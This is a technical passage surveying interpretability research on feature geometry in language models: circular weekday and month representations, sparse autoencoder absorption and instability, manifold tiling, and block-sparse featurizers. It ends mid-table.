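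Taken literally, the definition would exclude even seven points placed exactly on a circle, because any two of them lie on a line and so count as a simpler part that never occurs together with the rest. Values that filled the whole circle would avoid this problem. The case for the weekdays therefore depends on the graded scores and on whether the model also represents times between the days.

### Finding circles among SAE features

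An SAE could represent a plane with a couple of dictionary directions, but more than one would then be active at almost every point, and SAE training penalises this. Engels and colleagues argue that a large SAE will instead learn many directions within the plane, with small angles between neighbours. They therefore grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity and treated each group as a candidate subspace.

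Researchers sorted about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its features alone, leaving out tokens on which none of them was active, and plotted the principal components. They looked through about half of the clusters and found three that showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. The search in Mistral 7B found weekdays and months again, with "winter" between December and January.

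The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was more like a cone.

The months are unlikely to have fallen into calendar order by chance, even if the plot was chosen as the clearest of a few. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are about 20 million ways to order twelve items around a circle, compared with 360 for seven items.

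### "Two days after" as a rotation

Put Monday at an angle of 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each later day another 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees around. "Two days after" is then a rotation by 2 × 360/7 ≈ 102.9 degrees, which moves the point (x, y) to

(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y).

Adding two days moves Monday from (1, 0) to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. It moves Saturday from (−0.22, −0.97) to (1, 0), which is Monday, so the same rule works at the end of the week without a special case. With a one-hot code, the model would need a separate entry for each day's destination.

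For a fixed number of days, this rotation of the circle is a linear map. But the model has to read the number of days from the text, so it needs a nonlinear step: adding two variable angles a and b requires products, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every offset up to a full cycle.

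| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing. The two larger models also failed at the same arithmetic when given it explicitly, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token naming the day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that placed each day at its point on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. They compared the model's scores for the old and new answers.

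In early layers, the circle method worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying all five components, but that comparison is less informative because copying the components left traces of the original day elsewhere in the activation, which the circle method averaged away. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

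The plane from the SAE search also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, the score for the old answer minus the score for the new one averaged −2.58 with a probe fitted directly to the task and −2.01 with the SAE plane. When the researchers used both layer-8 probes in layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 but the fitted probe gave 0.03. So the SAE seems to have found a plane that matters across several layers, whereas the fitted probe was specific to layer 8.

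The researchers also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers suggested that it determines the day from the angle. Together, these experiments are good causal evidence that the plane carries enough information for later layers to identify the day, but they don't show that later layers rotate the representation.

Engels and colleagues also looked for intermediate times. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shifted towards Monday, and phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" shifted towards Wednesday. Olah proposed this sort of continuity as a sign of a single continuous feature. However, layer 30 is near the end of the 32-layer model, whereas the interventions worked in early layers.

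### Comparing lines, circles and clusters

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares possible shapes. The method starts with a hypothesis about how far apart the values of a concept should be. For example, 1 January and 31 December are at opposite ends of a line but next to each other on a circle. Under the cluster hypothesis, any two different values are equally far apart, as in a one-hot encoding.

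For each hypothesis, the method finds the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that best reproduces the required distances. It then measures the mismatch, called stress, on held-out activations. The researchers tried seven shapes, including logarithmic lines and semicircles, on short puzzles about three people. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, including Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

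Dates fitted a circle best when the question was about the order of events. Durations and frequencies of events fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so the step from days to weeks was about as long as the step from months to years. But the researchers had also spaced their test values logarithmically, and they caution that this may have produced the effect. The best-fitting shapes were largely the same across model families and sizes.

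The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the dates formed a circle at the date token but separate clusters at the end of the prompt. So the same model can represent the same dates in a structured way at one token and almost one-hot at another.

However, the comparison between shapes is somewhat biased. If a model stored the twelve months as orthonormal vectors, a linear projection could send them to any positions, including a perfect circle in calendar order. It could not turn them into twelve equidistant clusters in three dimensions, where at most four points can be equidistant. The comparison would therefore favor the circle even though the code was one-hot.

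Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions, and found that randomised labels fitted badly. A more direct control would use one scrambled order of the months throughout and check whether the circle fits worse. The plots by Engels and colleagues avoid this problem because principal component analysis does not use the calendar order.

Even with these controls, many scores were close. The researchers had to resample the data 500 times to establish a winner for each task, and they suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than flat and cylindrical maps in all three models. In Llama, the sphere scored 2.29 and the runner-up scored 2.12, where higher is better.

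They also added random noise to the subspaces they had found. Noise in as few as two dimensions of the first layer lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The models therefore depend on the information in these subspaces. The test doesn't show that they depend on the subspaces' shape, since noise would also damage a one-hot code stored in the same dimensions.

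### Features that are functions over a space

A model might represent a whole function, such as the probability that a meeting falls on each day of the week, instead of a single value. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a feature field. Its linear field probe has a separate vector w(z) for each point z in the function's domain, and the dot product of w(z) with the model's activation h gives the function's value at that point.

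They prove that the arrangement of these vectors determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. Suppose the vectors lie on a circle, with w(z) = (cos z, sin z). If the activation has coordinates (A, B) in that plane, the function is A cos z + B sin z, which has one peak and its lowest point on the opposite side of the circle. A model could use this function to represent "probably Tuesday". Representing "either Monday or Thursday, but not the days between" would take two peaks, so the vectors would have to extend into more dimensions.

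A LessWrong post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, lists four properties of a field of probes: they separate values well in all layers, their directions vary smoothly, one can interpolate between them, and a probe for one value works for nearby values but not distant ones. The last property helps distinguish a field from a collection of unrelated directions, because with one-hot features a probe for one value wouldn't work even for its neighbours.

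Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, approaches the same connection from the other side. The method searches for functions of a concept that a linear probe can predict from the activations. It takes the most predictable function first and requires each later one to be uncorrelated with those before it. If these functions are f₁, f₂ and so on, the curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …,

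where the u's are directions in activation space. For a plain circle of weekdays, the functions would be a cosine and a sine.

Modell applied this method to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the titles and release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was almost exactly the year, which fits earlier reports that a single direction represents time. But several other functions were also predictable. Rotating the first five gave functions that separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. On new titles, probes explained 34 to 44 per cent of the variance in each of these functions. For places in the United States, many of the functions identified individual states.

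The same subspace can therefore contain both a curve through time and a rough direction for each decade. The rotation was designed to find functions that are close to zero over most of their range, so the clear separation into decades is partly a result of the method. Still, a later layer could use either the curve or the decade directions.

Modell also added points from the time curve to the activations, which moved the model's answers about release dates towards the chosen year. The effect was strongest in layers 8 to 14 and disappeared by layer 20. Modell compared the altered runs only with unaltered ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that following the curve works better than moving along a straight line.

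### How common are irreducible features?

The search by Engels and colleagues produced very few clear examples. One objection is that people notice circles and familiar sequences and overlook everything else. *Notes on Geometry Papers* adds that the method discards tokens on which the cluster is inactive. The tokens left in the weekday cluster are mostly weekdays, so the main differences between them will separate the days.

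The scores help with this objection because calculating them doesn't require recognising anything. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two scores. Combining the scores differently moved the months to 105th. So the scores favour the known circles, but several clusters without an obvious interpretation scored higher. Some of those could be real features that nobody has understood.

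The search could also have missed features before anyone looked at a plot. In Mistral, it linked two dictionary directions only if their cosine was at least 0.5. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62 and would be linked. Neighbouring seasons on the same kind of circle would have a cosine of 0, so the search would not link them unless they shared a component for intensity or the SAE had learned further directions between them.

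On the other hand, there may really be few such features. Engels and colleagues prove that a model can store exponentially many small subspaces at nearly right angles. In their construction, however, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the subspace's dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for single directions. If no arrangement does much better, models are under strong pressure to use as few dimensions as possible. But the upper limit they prove is much higher than what their construction achieves, and the researchers say they don't know why they found so few examples.

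### One circle or many directions

Defenders of one-dimensional features can describe a circle as a collection of directions, one for each point, and Olah accepts this description in Anthropic's 2024 update. If the circle represents the days of the week, each day has its own ray from the origin, so a researcher can detect or strengthen "Tuesday" using a single direction. But a continuous circle contains infinitely many rays, and none has a special status.

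If later layers read only seven fixed rays, one for each day of the week, the choice of description would matter less. Seven features would describe what the model uses, though they would leave out the order of the days. If later layers also read positions between the days, a continuous feature is the simpler description.

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After discussion of the paper, they changed "linear" to "one-dimensionally linear". They agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace.

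### What a plot can miss

A projection keeps a few dimensions and discards thousands, so two points that coincide in a plot can be far apart in the full space. Olah warns that a clean shape in the first principal components can make the rest look like noise, even though the model may need those dimensions to separate neighbouring values.

A plot can also fail to show a circle that is there. Engels and colleagues saw no circle for the answer in the leading components at the final token of the weekday prompts. They then used regression to remove everything in Mistral's layer-25 activations that depended separately on the starting day or on the number of days, which accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. The answers formed a clear circle in the remainder, and adding that circle to the regression raised the explained variance to 91 per cent. They took this as a hint that the model might calculate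 with angles.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. This model also represents weekdays and months as circles at the tokens that name them. At the final token, it combines the starting point and the offset in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

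One experiment tested what layer 18 had computed by putting a small subspace of the activation from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14, since August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. Across the month prompts, the answer was either the expected sum or exactly 100 more in over 60 per cent of cases. Sums such as 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model therefore can't have been storing only a position on that circle.

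The opposite transfer also worked. When the researchers moved the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt, the model tended to answer February. The weekday results were less clear because Monday behaved like the number 5 instead of 1, which the researchers don't fully understand. But all the tasks seem to share a step that adds ordinary numbers, after which the model converts the sum back into a day, month or hour.

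The model's mistakes fit this account. For offsets of up to one cycle, most errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December, whereas a rotation would be equally easy anywhere on the circle.

These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the representation of the day or month at the point where the prompt named it. A model can take the month from a circular representation, do the addition in a different one, and convert the answer back to a circular one. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. But in Llama 3.1, a plot of the months would suggest that the model adds by rotating around the circle, which it doesn't do.

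## What sparse autoencoders recover when each feature is one direction

An SAE learns its dictionary from millions of activations, so researchers can use it to survey how a model stores concepts without choosing the concepts first. They do have to choose them when they plot the months or the weekdays. But every entry in the dictionary is a single direction, whatever shape the activations have, so inferring geometry from it requires some care.

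### What training rewards

As described earlier, an SAE rebuilds an activation h as ĥ, a weighted sum of dictionary directions. It computes the weights as z = ReLU(Wh + b), with learned W and b, and each direction has length 1. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z),

where R(z) penalises the use of many features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the older L1 version, R(z) is the sum of the values in z. TopK SAEs instead keep only the k largest values for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

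This objective assumes most of the linear representation hypothesis. It treats each feature as one direction with a nonnegative amount, and the activation as a sum of a few such features. Each active feature adds to the penalty separately, so two features that are always active together, such as the coordinates of a plane, are penalized as much as two unrelated ones. The objective doesn't require features to be orthogonal, and dictionary directions can lie very close together.

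Suppose a model stores the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could rebuild all of them with four features pointing east, north, west and south. Six of the days would then need two active features, and the feature values would add up to 1.27 per day on average. With seven features, one for each day, each day needs only one active feature, with a value of 1. Both sets of features rebuild the days exactly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same effect for a full circle, where small L1 SAEs slightly lowered their loss by covering the circle with more features.

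If a model encoded weekdays as one-hot vectors, a sparse autoencoder would also learn seven features, each active on one day. Its dictionary would differ from the one learned from the circular code only in the angles between features. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 on the circle and 0 in the one-hot code.

### What the success of SAEs shows

SAEs do much of what the one-hot picture predicts. If each activation is a sum of a few unrelated directions, an SAE should be able to reconstruct it well from a few features, and those features should have simple meanings. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features explained 72 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations with about 40 features active per token. Given short descriptions of SAE features, another language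 model can also predict where many of them are active. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists steering models and tracing circuits among the ways researchers have used such features.

However, an SAE can do well on these measures without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real activations, the paper compares ordinary SAEs with versions restricted to either random directions or random activation patterns.

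| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even causal editing, a test that should be harder to pass by luck, did not distinguish the two. So a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without being one of the variables the model computes with.

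### A mammal feature that skips cats

Larger dictionaries tend to break general features into specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a mild case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a capital "L" and another to those starting with a lower-case "l". This does little harm, since both features are easy to identify.

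Absorption is more misleading. In the earlier example, cat = 2m + c₁, where m is the mammal direction. An SAE with the directions m and c₁ needs two active features to represent a cat, with values 2 and 1. If it replaces c₁ with the direction of the whole cat vector, it needs only one, with value √5 ≈ 2.24. Both solutions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. The mammal feature then stays off for cats but still responds to mammals that have no feature of their own. If every mammal gets its own feature, the general one disappears, which completes the splitting.

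Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, the SAE merged the two directions and switched off the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

In Gemma, an SAE feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S" did not activate on "short", for which the SAE had a separate feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. But it was about five times as active as the general feature would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had little effect when the probe's direction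 was first removed from the feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption also occurred in the toy model, which had one direction per feature. This shows that a dictionary can misrepresent concepts that imply one another even if the model stores each as a direction, so absorption is not evidence against one direction per feature.

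### Different features from the same data

If an SAE found the model's own features, retraining it from a different random seed should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their initial weights, to see which features reappeared across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

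The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing stable features, even with four times as many removed to compensate for their lower frequency.

The individual directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they occupied changed little. The main dimensions spanned by the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as those in the same run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to one plane. The 80 features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

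This fits the idea that some concepts share a subspace that an SAE can describe with many equally good sets of directions. But the unstable features of GPT-2 spanned a region with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, which is hundreds of dimensions, far more than the two needed for a plane of weekdays. The 20 features in the synthetic plane were also single directions, so instability doesn't require continuous concepts.

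Instability also depends on the type of SAE. With about the same number of active features, L1 SAEs had almost no unstable features but explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs.

### Crystals, lobes and galaxies

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for structure at three scales in how the dictionary's directions are arranged. A strictly one-hot dictionary would have no meaningful structure of this kind. At the smallest scale, they found groups of features that formed approximate parallelograms, where the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". The parallelograms became clearer after the researchers removed directions for irrelevant properties such as word length.

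At the middle scale, features that were often active in the same texts tended to point in similar directions. Features for mathematics and code, for example, formed a cluster that the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. At the largest scale, the directions were far from evenly spread, with variance falling as a power law from one principal component to the next, most steeply in the middle layers.

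Absorption can produce such clusters. If cats and lions each get a feature for their whole vector, the two directions have a cosine of 4/5 because both contain the mammal part. The clusters are therefore good evidence that related activations overlap, which counts against a strict one-hot picture. They don't show whether the overlap is a single shared direction or a subspace in which position is meaningful.

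### Dictionaries with coarse and fine levels

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to protect general features. Bussmann and colleagues divided their dictionary of 65,536 features into nested parts, the smallest with 2,048 features. They trained the SAE to reconstruct the activation from each part alone, minimising the sum of the errors.

Suppose the smallest part contains the mammal direction m but no feature for cats. Its squared error on a cat is 1 if the mammal feature is active and 5 if it is inactive, so absorption increases the error. The best feature to add in the larger dictionary is then c₁, the part of the cat vector that the mammal feature leaves out.

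Matryoshka SAEs did well on the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues introduced. With 40 features active on average, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. They needed one feature per letter instead of three, and explained only slightly less of the variance (70 per cent, down from 72). In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE kept a general feature for female names alongside features for "Lily" and "Sue", whereas an ordinary SAE's general feature had stopped responding to "Lily".

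Muchane and colleagues built the hierarchy into the SAE, following the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed for categories. Each top-level feature has its own small subspace with a second SAE inside it, which can be active only if the parent feature is. In Gemma 2 2B, a marriage feature that responded to the word in several languages had separate sub-features for divorce and engagement. The hierarchical SAE also reconstructed activations better than a standard one, but this is weak evidence of nesting in the model, because the hierarchical SAE has an extra number to fit the activation with for each active parent.

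Parent and child features are also hard to identify in a dictionary. A common test counts one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test produces false parent-child pairs. In one GPT-2 dictionary, it made a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" a child of a feature for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature was weakly active on the political words. Features that are active on a large share of all tokens pass the test as parents of almost any other feature.

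Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that the parent's and child's directions both align closely with a linear probe for the child's concept. For cats, both m and c₁ have a positive dot product with 2m + c₁, so the pair could qualify. Their Tree SAE, designed to meet both conditions, found many more valid pairs than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs, but some of its pairs still failed.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent feature weakens as the child strengthens, without switching off. They found that both soft and full absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data. SAEs can recover coarse and fine features to some extent, but the methods that recover them best impose the levels during training. Their success shows that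 activations are compatible with a hierarchy, but not that the model has one.

### Capturing, shattering and diluting a manifold

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked what sparse autoencoders capture when the true units are curved shapes. They start from the working model described earlier, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the usual sum of scaled directions.

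An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it with little error. The group should have no more features than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a circle, which spans a plane, that means two features.

Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, with different features covering different parts. Under shattering, the parts hardly overlap, as when each weekday has its own feature. Under dilution, several features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. These features are too numerous and redundant to serve as coordinates, and too broad to label single values.

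Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a shape if its dictionary contains k directions that span the shape's k-dimensional subspace, it reconstructs the shape accurately, and the cosine between any two dictionary directions is smaller than 1/(2k − 1) in magnitude. For a circle, k = 2, so the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with seven features spaced evenly around the weekday circle exceeds this limit because neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.62.

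The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best coefficients, which can be negative. Because feature activations in a real SAE are never negative, the SAE needs at least three features to reconstruct a circle around the origin, and at least k + 1 for a shape that surrounds the origin in k dimensions.

### Forty-eight known shapes

The test of these ideas used synthetic data built from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each type had six versions, and each version lay in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the 48 shapes, plus a little noise. The TopK SAEs trained on this data had 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

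For each shape, they chose the few dictionary directions that best spanned it, discarded the values of all other features, and measured how much of the shape's true contribution remained. This score was highest when about four features could be active. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer features could be active and diluted them when many more could.

Four active features leave only one for each shape present, though, which is too few to rebuild most points on a circle exactly. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten features, and even the best setting captured them imperfectly. The test was also easy in another way. All 48 shapes together span only 126 dimensions, counting one for a line segment, so they could have fitted into the space without superposition. They overlapped only because the researchers placed them at random.

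### Years and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. To obtain activations for a concept, they varied one value in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Other prompts covered ages, colours, weekdays, years and places.

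The researchers again measured how many features it takes to rebuild each shape. The variance explained levelled off only well past the number of dimensions the shape spans. Rebuilding a shape takes an extra feature because values can't be negative, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds. The published curve averages over concepts and SAE types, so some combinations may come closer to capture than others.

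The value of each of the ten most important features for representing years was plotted against the year. Neuroscientists use similar plots, called tuning curves, to show how a neuron responds to, say, the angle of an edge. Many of the features rose and fell smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges. Most SAEs had some features that indicated the decade and others that became active every ten years, depending on the last digit.

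The last-digit features don't fit the description of tiling very well. A feature that is active in 1903, 1913 and 1923 covers many separate places on the curve, and "ends in 3" is itself a concept. The last-digit and decade features together form a compositional code, like the units for colour and shape in the earlier example. Part of what looks like a fragmented curve may therefore be two simpler variables, decade and last digit, that the model represents separately.

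Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a feature labelled as cold weather that is active at one end of the model's temperature curve and a feature labelled as extreme heat that is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone looking at either feature alone would have no reason to think the model represents temperature on a continuous scale. For weekdays, which the model arranges in a circle, each type of SAE divided the space around the circle differently, so the boundaries between "Monday" and "Tuesday" features partly depend on which SAE is used.

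The SAEs' feature values on the points of a given manifold were also closely related across SAE types, even though their dictionary directions matched poorly. Some of this similarity is expected, because the SAEs all reconstruct the same activations well.

### Grouping features by when they are active

If many features share a manifold, a researcher must find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the angles between them. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, a physics model of magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down.

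The method first records, for every activation, whether each feature is on (s = +1) or off (s = −1). It then fits a probability for each pattern of this kind:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j when all the others are held fixed. If feature j switches from off to on, the log-odds that feature i is on change by 4Jᵢⱼ. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same amount.

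Plain correlations would mix direct and indirect links. For example, features for scarves and snow might be active together only because both occur with a feature for winter. Once the model accounts for the winter feature, the coupling between the other two can be close to zero.

The couplings should also reveal how an SAE represents a manifold:

| | Features per manifold | On at any one point | Couplings |
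| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | about as many as its dimensions | all of them | positive |
| Shattering | many | one or very few | negative |
| Dilution | many | an overlapping subset | mixed |

Features of one manifold can either attract or exclude each other, so the next step ignores the signs of the couplings. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks groups the strongly coupled features. The researchers then check whether the values within each group vary mainly along a few dimensions, and plot the activations in the subspace the group spans.

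On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes best when roughly 8 to 16 features could be active. In Llama, the researchers compared five ways of measuring whether features belong together, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts most clearly, along with a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active when another is. The angles between dictionary directions did not separate them as clearly, which counts against relying on angles to find manifolds, though nine features make a small test.

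When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

A group found this way may not be a manifold. Seven one-hot features, one for each weekday, would also form a group, because they exclude one another and so would have strong negative couplings. They would pass the check on dimensions as well, because their values vary along only six dimensions. The evidence for a continuous shape has to come from the final plot, where nearby values should lie close together. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as a workaround until there are better tools.

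### Evidence that does not depend on the tool

An SAE returns directions for any geometry, so finding interpretable ones can't establish that concepts are directions, however many it finds. Tiling can't refute it either, because an SAE would also need many features if Llama stored 199 years as one-hot vectors. The evidence against one-hot storage comes from principal component analysis, which placed the activations for years on a curve in a few dimensions without using an SAE. The SAE results describe how feature directions reconstruct that curve.

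Whether a feature reappears across runs is more informative than whether it is interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features, those that reappear across runs, fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stable features therefore reflect something the model has learned. They are consistent with both orthogonal features and structured subspaces, however, because data that form seven tight clusters on a circle could produce the same seven directions in every run.

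The order among features is harder to attribute to SAE training. Training isn't given the order of the days, so the ring of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found among SAE features must come from the activations. Seven orthogonal directions would have no such order, because every pair would be separated by the same angle.

The experiment on "short", by contrast, suggests that a single direction carries the information the model uses for the yes-or-no property "starts with S". A probe trained on the original activations supplied that direction, and the model's spelling depended on the part of the "short" feature that lay along it. Neither result comes from a method that could use either a direction or a plane as a feature. That would require a method with larger units, such as a block-sparse featurizer.

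## What decompositions into subspaces recover

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) replaces the single directions of an SAE with small subspaces, or blocks, each of which switches on or off as a whole. One block can hold all of a concept that occupies a plane, as the day of the week might. If every concept has just one direction, most of a block's extra dimensions should go unused.

### From an activation to blocks and back

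In *Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026, Fel and colleagues describe three versions of the BSF. The simplest two work in four steps:

1. Encode the activation as a short list of coordinates for each block.
2. Compute the norm (the length) of each list.
3. Keep the k blocks with the largest norms and set the others to zero.
4. Decode by multiplying each remaining coordinate by its direction and adding up the results.

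The third version replaces the fixed k with a penalty on the norms. All three learn their blocks by minimising the squared error of the rebuilt activation.

Take the activation h = (3, 4, 1, 0) and three blocks with two orthonormal directions each. Block A spans the first two axes and block B the last two. Block C overlaps with both, since its directions are (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. If the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, we get:

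| Block | Coordinates | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 4) | 5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (2.83, 2.83) | 4 |

With k = 1, only A stays on, and the decoder returns (3, 4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. The norm of 5 measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position (3, 4) indicates which value it has. If the activation changes to (−3, 4, 1, 0), A still has the largest norm and only the position changes. A ReLU would turn the −3 into 0 and confine A to a quarter of its plane, so BSFs allow negative coordinates.

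With k = 2, the method keeps A and C, which largely describe the same part of h. Their sum is (3, 4, 0, 0) + (2, 2, 2, 2) = (5, 6, 2, 2), and the squared error rises to 13. Blocks A and B would have rebuilt h exactly. Training discourages such overlaps but doesn't always remove them.

Fel and colleagues derive the method from the working model described earlier. They assume that each concept is present with probability π and that its position is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. If the noise has variance σ², the most probable explanation of h minimises

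½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π).

A concept therefore pays once for being present, whatever its position.

### Recovering known shapes

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested BSFs on synthetic activations, each the sum of a few lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched every shape to one block and measured R², the share of the variance in the shape's true contribution that the block reproduced. The three BSFs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, with a ceiling of 0.99. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53 when allowed to use as many of its best directions as one block contains.

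Using subspaces is not enough on its own, however. An earlier method, MFA, also uses them but treats each activation as coming from only one. It scored 0.38 because an activation containing two concepts generally lies outside both subspaces. Modeling each activation as a sum of contributions from the subspaces raised the score to 0.88.

In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram published an independent test of the BSF, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They placed 128 synthetic features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, in a 128-dimensional space, with four present at a time. The BSF had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four at a time. These settings should be ideal for it, since no shape needs more than three dimensions. They compared the BSF with an SAE of equal size, both as trained and after grouping the SAE's features by when they were active.

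| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
| --- | --- | --- |
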